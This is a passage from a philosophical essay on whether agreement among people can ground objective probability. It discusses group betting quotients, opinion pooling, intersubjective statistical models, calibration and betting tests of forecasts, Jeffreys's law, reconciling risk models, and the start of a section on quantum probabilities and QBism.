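Some probabilities in medicine and population studies fall on the border between intersubjective and artefactual. For Gillies, artefactual and fully objective probabilities are propensities, while subjective and intersubjective probabilities are beliefs. He thinks that the natural sciences need propensities and the social sciences need beliefs. According to *Gillies’ Philosophical Theories of Probability, Chapter 9* (2014), part of his reason is that people in an economy react to what others do and to what they expect others to do, so we can't treat their actions as independent trials.

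The example of the investors comes from Gillies's reading of Keynes, as described in *Gillies on Probability and Uncertainty in Keynes’ Economic Thinking* (2014). Keynes wrote in 1937 that there was no scientific basis for calculating the price of copper twenty years ahead. Investors still have to act, so each relies on what the others seem to think. Keynes called the result a conventional judgment and warned that it could change suddenly and violently.

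Gillies therefore does not offer consensus as a replacement for chance. In his view, physicists who agree on a figure for radium share a belief about a propensity, while investors who agree about copper may share a belief that corresponds to no propensity. Someone who thinks agreement can replace chance must treat both as consensus probabilities and find another explanation for why we trust the physicists more. The obvious explanation is that the physicists have counted a great many decays and the investors have little data of that kind.

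Zappia (2021) objects in *A Comment on Donald Gillies’s «Difficulties in the Logical Interpretation of Probability»* that Keynes also discussed professional investors who know how flimsy the conventional judgment is and consider betting against it. These investors need probabilities of their own. Gillies can reply that his range includes personal probabilities as well as consensus ones. But then an investor can know the consensus without knowing whether to follow it, whereas knowing a chance is supposed to tell people what to expect.

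### Prices that nobody has to believe

Paula and Quentin could agree to buy and sell rain tickets at 0.50 while Paula's credence in rain stayed at 0.4 and Quentin's at 0.6. The opponent would then no longer have two prices to exploit.

In *Group level interpretations of probability* (2013), Darrell Rowbottom defends an interpretation of this kind. He identifies a group's degree of belief with the betting quotient its members agree on, which need not be a credence they share. This seems to fit the betting argument better than requiring shared belief, because an opponent can exploit only the prices people offer.

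Rowbottom's account also allows a consensus to rest on the members' combined knowledge. Suppose two doctors each start with a credence of 0.5 that a patient has an infection. One sees a blood test and the other sees a scan. Each result is four times as probable if the patient is infected as if not, so each doctor's credence rises to 0.8. If the two results are independent once we know whether the patient is infected, the combined evidence raises the odds from 1:1 to 16:1, a probability of about 0.94. The doctors should therefore agree on about 0.94, although each had a credence of 0.8 before the discussion.

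If they had both seen the same scan and nothing else, 0.8 would have been the right figure. Dawid argues more generally that someone who hears several experts' probabilities should typically adopt a figure different from any of theirs, even when the experts agree, because the right figure depends on how much of their information overlaps.

After talking, both doctors may themselves come to have a degree of belief of 0.94. In a large research project, though, perhaps nobody can follow all the evidence, but the team can still agree on a figure that takes account of it. Rowbottom (2010), in *The indispensability of intersubjective probability*, argues that group probabilities can be better than individual ones for this reason and because members can correct one another's mistakes.

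He thinks this advantage remains even if objective Bayesians are right that rational credences must meet standards beyond coherence, such as matching known frequencies. Rowbottom's distinction between intersubjective and interobjective interpretations is most naturally understood as the group version of the dispute between subjective and objective Bayesians. On an intersubjective interpretation, a group's agreed prices need only be coherent, while on an interobjective one they must also meet further standards of rationality. For example, a team that knows 30 of 100 lottery tickets will win could ignore this and coherently agree on 0.9 for every ticket, but the further standards would require 0.3.

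### Can a group escape the loss?

Like an individual, a group can avoid a sure loss by refusing some bets. Bovens and Rabinowicz examine a case in which refusing is the rational choice. Three players with a common goal sit in the dark, each wearing a hat whose colour, black or white, was decided by a fair coin. The hats are not all the same colour in six of the eight arrangements, so everyone's credence that the colours differ is 3/4. When the light comes on, each player sees the others' hats but not their own. At least one player must see two matching hats, and that player's credence falls to 1/2.

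*A Dutch book for group decision-making?* describes how a bookmaker might exploit this. Before the light comes on, the bookmaker sells the group a $3 ticket that pays $4 if the colours differ. Afterwards, the bookmaker offers to buy one such ticket for $2, a fair price for anyone with a credence of 1/2. If somebody accepts, the group loses $1 whatever the colours are.

But a player who sees two matching hats should decline. If her own hat is different, she is the only player who sees a matching pair, so she will certainly be the seller and will lose $2. If her hat matches, all three players see matching pairs and are willing to sell. If the bookmaker then picks one of them at random, she has only a one-in-three chance of making the $2 profit. Her expected result is

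(1/2 × −$2) + (1/2 × 1/3 × $2) ≈ −$0.67.

Selling whenever someone sees a matching pair is also bad for the group, because it loses $2 in six arrangements and gains $2 in only two. In *Bets on hats*, Bovens and Rabinowicz (2011) conclude that the apparent sure loss depends on the mistaken assumption that people always bet at the rate given by their credence.

This weakens the inference from different credences to a sure loss. Gillies could fairly reply that the players meet only one of his conditions, because they share a goal but decide independently. If they could talk, they would tell one another the colours of their hats and no longer disagree.

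The argument does not apply to groups without a common interest. Suppose Paula and Quentin have separate accounts. The opponent still takes 0.20 from the two of them together, but neither is certain to lose, since one of them gains 0.40. They could instead bet with each other. If Quentin buys a rain ticket from Paula for 0.50, each expects to gain 0.10 by their own credences, so their disagreement can be a reason to bet rather than to agree.

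A defender can point out that people often have a common interest without sharing a bank account, and that disagreement can cost them money even if nobody bets. Suppose two wards of a hospital treat similar patients. A complication costs the hospital £1,000, and a treatment that prevents it costs £500. Doctors in one ward put the probability of the complication at 0.4 and don't give the treatment, while doctors in the other put it at 0.6 and do. Unless exactly half of untreated patients develop the complication, one of the wards is following the more expensive policy. This is a good reason for the doctors to compare their evidence, but it applies only because they work for the same hospital. Physicists in rival laboratories agree about radium without sharing a budget, so something else must explain their agreement.

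### Any number would do

A common purse gives Paula and Quentin a reason to agree on a price, but no reason to choose a particular one. Agreeing on 0.50 protects their account from the opponent's trick, and so does agreeing on 0.99. A defender could fairly reply that the original sure-loss argument doesn't determine an individual's credences either. The group argument therefore has the same limitation as coherence, and the number must be chosen on some other basis.

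Gillies answers that consensus comes from discussion. If members still disagree after talking, they could take an average. Hill (2023), in *Confidence, consensus and aggregation*, describes linear pooling as the most popular proposal. It takes a weighted average of the members' credences, using weights that someone has to choose. With equal weights, Paula and Quentin would settle on 0.5. If Quentin's opinion counted three times as much as Paula's, they would settle on 0.55.

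Averaging can also give different answers depending on whether people average before or after taking account of new evidence. Suppose Paula's credence in rain is 0.1 and Quentin's is 0.9, and they agree that a low barometer reading is nine times as probable before a wet day as before a dry one. If they average first, their shared credence is 0.5, and it rises to 0.9 after a low reading. If they each take account of the reading first, Paula moves to 0.5 and Quentin to about 0.99, and the average is 0.74.

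A couple who average at every stage are therefore open to another sure loss. An opponent can sell them a rain ticket for 0.90 on condition that the reading is low, and buy it back for 0.74 if it is. A small side bet on the reading makes their loss certain. They can avoid this by averaging once and then revising the shared figure. Hill proposes a different rule that accounts for people's confidence in their beliefs and gives the same result whether they combine their opinions before or after the evidence arrives.

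### Sharing a model

Dawid, who published *Intersubjective Statistical Models* in 1982, approached agreement differently, by asking where statistical models come from. In an interview with Vovk and Shafer (2023), *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid*, he explained his idea that a model is what people with different views have in common. This kind of agreement doesn't require people to pool their money.

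Suppose Paula and Quentin are about to toss a drawing pin many times and both consider the tosses exchangeable. By de Finetti's theorem, both then predict as if the tosses were independent with an unknown long-run frequency, and they can differ only in the weights they give to its possible values. In *Modelling*, the statisticians Bernardo and Smith (2000) follow Dawid in calling the shared model intersubjective and the weights subjective. They think most observers would treat such tosses as exchangeable, whatever their exact credences.

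Paula might spread her weight evenly, while Quentin predicts as if he had already seen three tosses land point up and one land point down. Her credence that the first two tosses will both land point up is 1/3, and his is 0.6. But they agree on some conditional probabilities. If both suppose that the long-run frequency is 0.7, both must give that result a probability of 0.49. If they learn that six of the first ten tosses landed point up, but not which ones, both must give it a probability of 6/10 × 5/9, or 1/3.

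Dawid described two ways to build such models. One starts with a symmetry that people share, such as exchangeability. The other starts with a summary of the data, such as the number of tosses that landed point up, and finds the simplest beliefs, which can be mixed to produce all the others. For the drawing pin, these simplest beliefs are those of people who are certain of the long-run frequency.

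Shared symmetries can also lead to models for measurements. If scientists agree that the probability of a set of measurement errors depends only on the sum of their squares, however many measurements they make, they must treat the errors as independent draws from a bell curve centred on zero, and can disagree only about its width. Adrian Smith, who co-wrote *Modelling*, worked on intersubjective models of this type.

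Bernardo and Smith argue that people who share a model can have a productive scientific discussion because they disagree only about the model's unknown parameters, and shared data will tend to bring their views on these closer together. They see no real role for objectivity beyond this, except as a convenient but potentially misleading word for shared belief.

However, a shared model depends on shared information. An administrator who knows nothing about individual students may treat their examination results as exchangeable. If the administrator learns that 20% of the students fail, the administrator's credence that Karl will fail should be 0.2. A teacher who knows that Karl is unusually bright can accept the same overall failure rate but should expect him to pass. Dawid points out that the administrator would no longer judge the results exchangeable after learning what the teacher knows.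 The group that shares the model may therefore include only people who know equally little about how the students differ.

Gelman and Hennig doubt that exchangeability ever matches anyone's beliefs exactly, since few people would keep ignoring the order of the results if the drawing pin began to alternate. Dawid (2004), in *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World*, adds that observation can't directly test exchangeability, and that everyone who accepts it could be certain that a long-run frequency exists when it doesn't. If scientists adopt the assumption mainly for convenience, their shared model resembles Rowbottom's agreed prices more than a shared belief.

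Bernardo and Smith's best answer is to enlarge the model. Paula and Quentin could add a number that measures how much each toss depends on the one before, with zero meaning no dependence. They could then use the data to judge whether they need it. This helps only with departures from the original model that somebody has thought of.

*Coherence, charity and triangulation in statistical modelling* (2026) draws on the philosopher Donald Davidson's work on how people interpret one another to argue that people can agree without using exactly the same model. Suppose Paula thinks that each toss of the pin independently has a probability of 0.6 of landing point up. Quentin thinks the probability is 0.8 after a toss that landed point up and 0.3 after one that landed point down. Both expect 60% of a long series of tosses to land point up. But Paula's probability that ten particular consecutive tosses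 late in the series will all land point up is about 0.006, while Quentin's is about 0.08.

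## Testing agreed probabilities against what happens

Paula and Quentin could compare their models of the drawing pin by tossing it many more times, and the results would probably favour one model. People can test any agreed figure this way if it yields forecasts of many events. The agreement proposal needs such tests because coherence and a common purse allow a group to agree on almost any number.

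### Matching forecasts with frequencies

A set of forecasts is calibrated if the sum of the probabilities equals the number of events that happen. Someone who gives rain a probability of 0.3 on each of ten days is calibrated if it rains on three of them. People usually hold weather forecasters to a stricter standard, which compares days with the same forecast. It should rain on 30% of the days when they say 0.3 and on 80% of the days when they say 0.8.

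Even this standard can be easy to meet. In the following table, three forecasters cover the same ten days, five of which are wet. Brier's rule penalizes each forecast by the squared difference between the forecast and the result, and the last column gives the average penalty.

| Forecasts for rain | Wet days | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 every day | 5 of 10 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 on five days, 0.2 on the other five | 4 of 5, then 1 of 5 | 0.16 |
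| 1 on five days, 0 on the other five | 5 of 5, then 0 of 5 | 0 |

All three forecasters are perfectly calibrated. But the one who says 0.5 every day only states the overall frequency of rain (the base rate), which doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Brier's rule rewards forecasts for being informative as well as calibrated. In *Calibration* (1983), van Fraassen compares this to wanting a scientific theory to be both informative and true. The two aims conflict, since bolder forecasts are more likely to be wrong.

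A forecaster can also be perfectly calibrated while giving probabilities that contradict each other. In van Fraassen's example, a forecaster gives the same three probabilities on each of 100 days: 0.3 for rain, 0.5 for rain or snow, and 0.3 for rain, snow or hail. It never rains, but it snows on 50 days and hails on another 10. Half of the statements given probability 0.5 are true, as are 60 of the 200 given 0.3, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. Yet the forecaster considers rain, snow or hail less probable than rain or snow. Checking calibration separately for each kind of forecast reveals the mistake.

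Van Fraassen also proves a frequency version of the sure-loss theorem. Probabilities obey the standard rules if and only if they are potentially calibrated. Forecasts are potentially calibrated if, for any margin of error, one can imagine further cases that the person would judge alike, with results that bring the frequencies within that margin of the forecasts. Someone who gives 1/6 to rain and 1/6 to no rain fails this condition, because the two frequencies must add up to 1, so at least one forecast is wrong by 1/3 or more. The theorem gives frequentists a reason to be coherent that doesn't involve betting, but it leaves people as free as before to choose their numbers.

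Dawid makes the test harder to pass by also requiring calibration on selected subsets of days. If wet and dry days alternate, a forecaster who always says 0.5 is calibrated over the whole period but not over every second day. In the strictest version, the tester may use anything the forecaster knew in advance to select days, for example by picking only Tuesdays that follow two wet days. Coherent forecasters can't reasonably object to this test, because they are certain that their own forecasts would pass it in an endless series.

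This strict test forces forecasters with the same information to agree in the long run. If one forecaster's probability of rain were at least 0.1 higher than the other's on infinitely many days, a tester with their information could work out both forecasts and select those days. The two average forecasts for those days would differ by at least 0.1, so the frequency of rain couldn't match both.

However, no forecasting method is guaranteed to pass. It might rain on exactly the days when the method gives rain a probability below 0.5, and then the method would be badly wrong on those days and on all the others. Dawid also points out that a forecaster could change any finite number of forecasts without affecting the long-run result, so the theorem never determines the probability of rain on a particular day.

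People can also pass some tests without any expertise. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) describes a method by Foster and Vohra for making calibrated forecasts of any series of results without knowing what produces the results. The method avoids the difficulty about rain by choosing its forecasts partly at random. Sandroni later proved that if a test is sure to pass someone who knows the true probabilities, someone who doesn't know them can find a way to pass it too. Tests that compare two forecasters are harder to pass without this knowledge.

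### Betting against a forecaster

Vovk tests forecasts by betting against them. The test has two main players, a forecaster and a sceptic, and the sceptic starts with a capital of 1.

1. The forecaster announces a probability for each possible result of the next trial. These probabilities are the prices of tickets that pay 1 if the result occurs.
2. The sceptic divides the capital among the tickets in any way, but may not go into debt.
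3. The result comes in and the winning tickets pay. The sceptic takes the proceeds into the next round.

Suppose the forecaster says 0.5 for rain every day, and the sceptic always spends 70% of the capital on rain tickets and 30% on dry ones. The capital is multiplied by 1.4 on a wet day and by 0.6 on a dry one. The bet is fair by the forecaster's probabilities, since the average of 1.4 and 0.6 is 1. After 100 days, the sceptic has about 3,700 times the starting capital if it rained on 70 of them, but less than 0.0002 times the starting capital if it rained on 50.

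The money is imaginary, and the sceptic's capital measures the evidence against the forecasts. Vovk borrows a scale from the geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys, on which a capital above 10 is strong evidence and a capital above 100 is decisive. A theorem by the French mathematician Jean Ville supports this scale by showing that, if the forecasts are the true probabilities, the capital has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. A personalist can say, without mentioning true probabilities, that coherent forecasters must be at least 99% confident that a sceptic who bets against them will never reach 100.

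Low capital doesn't prove that the forecasts are good, because the sceptic may have missed a flaw in them. If wet and dry days alternate, a sceptic who bets the same way every day will make no lasting gain against a constant forecast of 0.5. One who notices the pattern can double their capital every day, turning 1 into 128 in a week.

The betting test also tests calibration. Vovk gives a strategy which guarantees that, after a million rounds, either the sceptic has at least 100 or the average forecast is within 0.01 of the observed frequency.

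De Finetti also used bets, but only to expose incoherence, which one can detect without observing any outcomes. Vovk's sceptic makes money even from coherent forecasters if their forecasts fit the results badly enough.

### From opinions to written rules

Vovk uses these tests to explain how subjective probabilities can gradually become more objective. He calls one person's forecasts personal, forecasts shared by a group intersubjective, and forecasts that come from a written rule impersonal. In his view, only impersonal forecasts come close to being objective, and only when it is clear where the rule applies and sceptics have seriously tried to bet against it and failed.

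His examples include the rule that all outcomes of a fair coin, die or roulette wheel are equally probable, and the genetic rule for red-green colour blindness, which covers every combination of parents. If the father is unaffected, a daughter has a probability of 0 of being colour-blind. If the mother is colour-blind, a son has a probability of 1. If the father is colour-blind and the mother carries the gene, a child of either sex has a probability of 1/2. Some of these forecasts are very easy to test, because a single colour-blind child where the rule gives a probability of 0 would refute it.

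A written rule has a clear advantage over a group of experts because it gives the same figure whoever applies it. Its past results are therefore evidence about the same rule that people will use tomorrow, whereas experts may retire, disagree or follow a fashion. But a written rule can become inaccurate when the world changes. A table of death rates from 1950 is as impersonal as the genetic rule, and an insurer who relied on it now would lose customers. The genetic rule has lasted both because it was written down and because inheritance still works the same way.

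This means that the agreement proposal needs a further condition. A consensus gives a probability the authority that people ascribe to chance only if the consensus has survived tests that somebody wanted it to fail.

### Jeffreys's law

If two rules could both survive testing and still give very different forecasts, it would be hard to call either one objective. According to Jeffreys's law, this can't go on indefinitely. Dawid named the law in 1984 after a remark by Jeffreys that predictions from a well-tested law become almost certain "whether the law is true or not", though Dawid admitted that he was distorting what Jeffreys meant.

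Vovk's version uses a measure of how similar two forecasts are, the Hellinger integral. For forecasts P and Q of the next result,

H(P, Q) = the sum, over all possible results y, of √(P(y) × Q(y)).

H is 1 if the forecasts are identical and less than 1 otherwise. For forecasts of 0.5 and 0.7 for heads, it is √(0.5 × 0.7) + √(0.5 × 0.3), or about 0.979.

Now let a sceptic bet separately against both forecasters, starting with 1 in each game, and let K₁ and K₂ be the two capitals. Jeffreys's law states that the sceptic has a strategy that guarantees, after n rounds,

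√(K₁ × K₂) = 1/(H₁ × H₂ × … × Hₙ),

where H₁ is the Hellinger integral in the first round, and so on. The left-hand side is the geometric mean of the capitals.

The proof is short. In each round, the sceptic makes a compromise forecast R(y) = √(P(y) × Q(y))/H. Dividing by H makes these probabilities add up to 1. In both games, the sceptic then spends a share R(y) of the capital on tickets for each result y. If y happens, K₁ changes by a factor of R(y)/P(y) and K₂ by a factor of R(y)/Q(y). The product of these factors is

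R(y)²/(P(y) × Q(y)) = 1/H².

This is the same for every y, so the geometric mean grows by a factor of 1/H whatever happens.

If one forecaster always says 0.5 and the other always says 0.7, the geometric mean of the sceptic's capitals grows by about 2.2% each round and reaches 100 after about 216 rounds. At least one of the capitals must then be 100 or more. The table shows the capitals after 216 tosses for three numbers of heads.

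| Heads in 216 tosses | Capital against "0.5" | Capital against "0.7" |
|---|---|---|
| 108 (50%) | 0.008 | 1.2 million |
| 130 (60%) | 91 | 110 |
| 151 (70%) | 660,000 | 0.015 |

The law also applies to forecasts that change from round to round. Quentin's forecasts for the drawing pin depend on the previous toss, while Paula's don't, and the sceptic can discredit at least one of the two forecasters within 200 tosses. Smaller differences take much longer to settle. For constant forecasts of 0.50 and 0.51, the geometric mean takes about 92,000 rounds to reach 100.

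Dawid and Vovk suggest in *Jeffreys's law for general games of prediction* (2009) that Blackwell and Dubins's merging theorem was perhaps the first instance of the law. But that theorem guaranteed agreement only "almost surely", and critics asked whose probability this was. Vovk's result avoids the question because it holds for every possible series. *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability* (2007) notes another advantage of this approach, which is that it specifies exactly how the sceptic should bet.

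Blackwell and Dubins covered forecasts of the whole future, and *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (Vovk 2023) extends the betting argument to these. Either the two forecasters' probabilities for all future events converge with each other, or the sceptic's capital against at least one of them grows without limit. There is no bound on how long this takes, and the argument works only if the forecasters learn the outcomes. If nobody ever discloses them, two people can repeat different forecasts forever and the sceptic will never make any money.

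Vovk connects this result with the theory that a statement is true if it corresponds to reality, and with the theory, which he traces to Peirce, that truth is the point on which opinions converge. He treats a sceptic's growing capital as a sign that the forecasts don't correspond to reality, so his theorem implies that forecasters whose forecasts continue to correspond to reality must also converge.

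The theorem doesn't imply that forecasters who agree will succeed. If two forecasters both say 0.5 and the coin has two heads, they agree perfectly, but a sceptic can ruin them both. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that anyone will succeed. In the middle row of the table, both forecasters are close to the threshold for decisive evidence, and a third who said 0.6 would have beaten them.

Lasting success also doesn't show that real chances produced the results. The proof does not rely on them, and it would still work if a malicious person chose each result after hearing the forecasts. Someone who believes in real chances may say that only they could explain why some forecasters succeed for so long, but that claim needs a separate argument.

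### One patient, several risks

Betting and calibration both test a series of forecasts, while a patient usually wants to know about one case. In 2013, the actress Angelina Jolie wrote that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. Dawid thinks the figure came from the website of a genetic testing company, which gave a risk of "up to 87%" by age 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes. He asks whether she was right to treat a group's frequency as her own risk.

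Other good methods might have given her very different figures. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, reports that Lemeshow and colleagues compared two methods for predicting deaths in intensive care, using data from 11,320 patients. The methods were about equally well calibrated and equally good at separating patients who died from those who survived, and on average their figures differed by only one percentage point. But for 19.8% of the patients, the two figures were more than 20 points apart. One method used 12 risk factors and the other 13, and they had only three in common.

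Stern gives a small example of how this can happen. Three of six patients will die. A method puts two of these three and one survivor in a high-risk group, and assigns a risk of 2/3 to each patient in that group and 1/3 to each of the others. These risks are perfectly calibrated. There are nine ways to group the patients like this, all equally accurate, and every patient is at high risk in some of these groupings and at low risk in others.

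Dawid answers that a risk is always relative to the information behind it. Suppose one doctor knows only patients' ages, another also has their blood tests, and each is calibrated on every group that their own information can pick out. Among the patients to whom the first doctor gives a risk of 0.4, the second doctor's figures might range from 0.1 to 0.9, but they must average 0.4. Neither doctor has made a mistake that the other could point out using only the first doctor's information.

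Relative risks of this kind make sense even if everything is determined in advance. Someone who knew enough would then give every patient a risk of 0 or 1, but a doctor with less information should still use figures in between.

Dawid recommends using the more detailed information if it is available, but cautions that detailed forecasts are harder to validate because fewer past cases resemble the new one. A parole board might therefore reasonably consider only a few characteristics that the law specifies. He concludes that there are no objective individual risks. An expert who assesses whether a prisoner will commit a violent act can offer only a personal probability, which others should trust to the extent that the expert's previous forecasts have passed tests.

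### Reconciling two models

Roth and colleagues are more optimistic about disagreements like the one over intensive care. They show that two people who accept the same data can always use a large disagreement between their models to improve at least one of them. A model here is any rule that turns a person's recorded characteristics into a probability.

The two people first choose a margin ε, such as 0.1, and a share of the population α, such as 0.05. They then repeat the following steps.

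1. Find everyone for whom the models differ by more than ε. If these people make up less than α of the population, stop.
2. Divide them into those to whom model A gives the higher probability and those to whom model B does.
3. In each group, compare each model's average forecast with the actual frequency. Since the models' averages differ by more than ε, they can't both be within ε/2 of the frequency.
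4. Take the model and group with the worst error, counting both its size and the number of people affected. Shift that model's forecasts for the whole group by the amount of the error.

For example, suppose model A gives a fifth of all patients a 0.2 risk of a complication, model B gives them 0.6, and the models agree about everyone else. Half of these patients turn out to have the complication, so A is wrong by 0.3 and B by 0.1. The procedure raises A's figure to 0.5. This lowers A's Brier score, its average squared error over all patients, by 0.2 × 0.3², or 0.018. If ε is 0.05, a second round lowers B's figure to 0.5, and the models agree.

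The theorem gives three guarantees, where B₁ and B₂ are the models' Brier scores at the start.

- The procedure stops after at most (B₁ + B₂) × 16/(αε²) rounds.
- Each round lowers the Brier score of the model it corrects by at least αε²/16.
- At the end, the models differ by more than ε for less than a share α of the population.

The number of corrections is limited because each one lowers a score by at least a fixed amount and no score can fall below 0. With ε = 0.1, α = 0.05 and starting scores of 0.2, the limit is 12,800 rounds.

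So far this assumes that people know the true frequency in every group. If they have only a sample, they need a number of cases of the order of

log(1/δ)/(α³ε²),

leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic factors. With probability at least 1 − δ, the models will then differ by more than ε for at most a share 2α of the population. Estimating the frequency in a single group of size α takes about log(1/δ)/(αε²) cases, so with α = 0.05 the whole reconciliation needs roughly 400 times as many. The cases must be a fresh random sample that neither person used to build a model. It makes no difference how complicated the models are.

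This is still a lot of data for many medical questions. For intensive care, with ε = 0.2 and α = 0.1, 1/(α³ε²) is already 25,000, more than twice the number of patients in the comparison. But the formula covers the worst case, and the procedure seems to do better in practice. Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues tested it on five datasets, on subjects such as reoffending, crime rates and credit, in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025). They built pairs of models that were about equally accurate but made different predictions, and the procedure quickly made each pair almost identical.

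Two reconciled models may still disagree about some people. Roth and colleagues discuss Kasey, who is among the 1% still in dispute. They suggest that a panel of experts could examine such cases, or that Kasey could get the benefit of the doubt, since few people are in his position. A small remaining difference can also matter if the two probabilities fall on either side of a threshold. A doctor who treats everyone with a risk above 0.25 will treat a patient if the estimate is 0.26 but not if it is 0.24. *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (2024) addresses this problem by trying to reconcile the recommended actions as well as the probabilities.

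Roth and colleagues promise that forecasters can reach agreement, but not that the probabilities they agree on will be true. They imagine two worlds. In one, the probability of rain is 1/2 every day. In the other, God chose half of the days at random before time began and made rain certain on those days and impossible on the rest. We could not tell from any record of the weather which world we live in. Two forecasters who both say 0.5 will therefore have no disagreement to reconcile, even if a third could predict the rain more accurately.

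If a third forecaster appears, the procedure can start again. Roth and colleagues show that the same data can be used for a very large number of such challenges, because each successful challenge improves the model and the model can improve only so much. They think this kind of agreement makes individual probabilities objective, at least in the sense of being intersubjective. It is a better reason to call them objective than a vote would be, since each side revises its probabilities only where the data show they were wrong.

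### Probabilities as outputs of a method

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that every probability comes from a prediction method. The method consists of an abstraction, which selects some facts about the situation, and a predictor, which turns those facts into a number. For Jolie, the abstraction was "a woman with this mutation" and the predictor was a table of frequencies. A different abstraction or table would have given a different risk.

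Höltgen applies this even to casinos. A gambler about to roll an eight-sided and a twenty-sided die ignores the croupier's name and the surface of the table, and considers only the symmetry of the dice. This gives any particular pair of faces a probability of 1/8 × 1/20, or 1/160. The figure seems to belong to the dice because hardly any further information that people can get would change it. But in the 1960s, the mathematicians Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted roulette results better than the usual equal probabilities, and used it successfully in casinos.

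If probabilities are constructed in this way, we need to know what makes some of them better than others. Höltgen proposes judging them by their calibration on finite sets of events, because the purpose of probabilities is to predict how many events of a certain kind will happen. Such predictions are useful whenever someone cares how many of these events happen but not which ones.

In his example, you are deciding whether to carry an umbrella. You lose 1 unit of value if you carry it on a dry day, 3 units if you leave it at home on a wet day, and nothing otherwise. You can expect to lose less by carrying it whenever the probability of rain is above 0.25.

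Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.1 on 60 days and 0.6 on 40 days, and is calibrated on both sets, so that it rains on 6 of the 60 days and 24 of the 40. You lose 3 units when it rains and you have no umbrella, and 1 unit when you carry one on a dry day. You leave the umbrella at home on the 60 days, expecting to lose 60 × 0.1 × 3 = 18 units, and carry it on the 40 days, expecting to lose 40 × 0.4 × 1 = 16. Your actual losses match these amounts, 34 units in all. Höltgen proves that if forecasts are calibrated on every set of events that matter equally to someone, the total value that person expects equals the total they get.

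A forecaster who gives the base rate of 0.3 every day is also calibrated, but if you followed those forecasts you would carry the umbrella on all 100 days. You would correctly expect to lose 70 units, about twice as much as with the better forecasts. People can use calibrated forecasts to predict how much they will lose under a policy, but they need informative forecasts to find a policy that loses less.

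The theorem also specifies which sets of forecasts need to be calibrated, which Höltgen finds unclear in Dawid. These sets depend on what people are trying to do. Someone whose umbrella is useless in strong wind, for example, needs rain forecasts that are calibrated on windy days in particular. On this view, the reference class problem is a practical choice between methods rather than a search for the one correct class.

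People can't check calibration until the events have happened, so they have to rely on past results. Höltgen partly justifies relying on them. Suppose a method's forecasts are too high by 0.2 on average over a large population of cases. They would appear too high by less than 0.05 in fewer than 0.4% of all possible samples of 500 cases. A good record in a large sample is therefore unlikely to be misleading, provided the sample resembles the cases still to come. Höltgen doesn't claim to prove that it will, and nobody else in this dispute can either.

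His account is less useful to people facing a single grave decision. He concedes that someone choosing a treatment for breast cancer can hardly rely on calibration over so few events. He sensibly suggests judging the policy behind a decision rather than the decision itself, and being more cautious when the stakes are high, but this doesn't quite answer Jolie's question.

Höltgen shows that people can explain why probabilities are useful without assuming that true ones exist. His argument doesn't establish his stronger conclusion that there are no true probabilities for the methods to discover. Every measurement of a mountain's height also depends on an instrument and a procedure, but the mountain still has a height. He acknowledges that his view would be hard to distinguish from Lewis's if one predictor were objectively the best and we were willing to call it true.

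### When somebody knows more

Doctors who know only their patients' ages may all agree that a certain patient has a 0.4 risk of dying within a year, while doctors who have also seen the blood tests all agree on 0.9. Both groups can be perfectly calibrated, but the patient can hardly have two chances of dying in the same year unless chances are also relative to information. Gallow accepted something like this for his slot machine, which had two different chances of paying out. If chance is instead a single fact about the patient, doctors can agree on a probability given certain information without having agreed on the patient's chance of dying.

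A believer in chance could say that the real chance is the figure forecasts settle on as people add more information. Dawid calls this the "deep" risk and doubts that it exists for most human affairs. There is no obvious reason why the figures should settle. Checking whether they do would also be hard because, as in Anna's case, the comparison group shrinks with each added detail. For a coin toss, enough detail about the thumb, the coin and the air might push the figure to 0 or 1.

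Vovk's test, by contrast, takes no account of what a forecaster could have known. Suppose everyone gives heads a probability of 0.5 on each toss of a coin, and no sceptic has ever made money betting against this forecast. Then someone uses a high-speed camera to measure each toss as it leaves the thumb, and gives one side a probability of 0.9. If the favoured side comes up in 18 of the first 20 tosses, a sceptic who copied these forecasts to bet against 0.5 will have multiplied their money by about 1,600.

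The old consensus was a reasonable response to what people knew, and it had passed every available test. Its success showed only that nobody had yet found information that would improve on it. A defender of the agreement proposal can accept this, because people who have the camera's measurements will agree on new figures. But the defender must admit that the earlier agreement was partly about the limits of what people could measure.

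Radium seems to be different. Physicists have found no measurement of an atom that would let a newcomer predict its decay better than their agreed probability does, and whether such a measurement could exist is a question about quantum theory.

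## Quantum probabilities and QBism

In the standard version of quantum theory, no measurement of an intact radium atom could help anyone predict when it will decay. Two atoms may be alike in every respect, yet one may decay today and the other in a thousand years. Quantum theory is therefore the strongest case for objective chances, and it was Popper's main reason for introducing propensities. But the physicists who developed QBism accept the theory's predictions and still agree with de Finetti that every probability is somebody's credence.

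### States, measurements and the Born rule

The spin of an electron is the simplest example of a quantum property. Physicists can measure spin along any direction, and each measurement has only two possible results. The results are "up" and "down" along the vertical direction, "right" and "left" along one horizontal direction, and "forward" and "back" along the horizontal direction perpendicular to that one. If a physicist gets "up" and immediately repeats the measurement, she gets "up" again. If she measures along the right-left direction in between, the next vertical measurement is as likely to give "down" as "up".

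A quantum state is a mathematical object that gives a probability for every result of every measurement one could make on a system. The Born rule, named after the physicist Max Born, is the rule for calculating these probabilities. In its general form it is P(E) = tr(ρE), where the matrix ρ stands for the state, the matrix E stands for the result, and "tr" means adding up the diagonal entries of their product. For spin it is much simpler. If the state makes "up" certain, and someone measures along a direction tilted by an angle θ from the vertical, the probability of the result on the upper side is

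cos²(θ/2).

This is 1 when there is no tilt, 3/4 at 60 degrees and 1/2 at 90 degrees.

DeBrota and Stacey (2019), in *FAQBism*, point out that the probabilities of "up", "right" and "forward" are enough to specify the whole state of a spin. They conclude that whatever status we give to quantum states, we must give to at least some probabilities. Quantum theory also limits the three numbers. If they are p, q and r, then

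(2p − 1)² + (2q − 1)² + (2r − 1)² ≤ 1.

Someone who is certain of "up" must therefore give "right" and "forward" a probability of 1/2 each. Coherence alone would let a person be certain of all three, because nobody can make all three measurements on an electron at once and settle the bets together.

### Versions without chance

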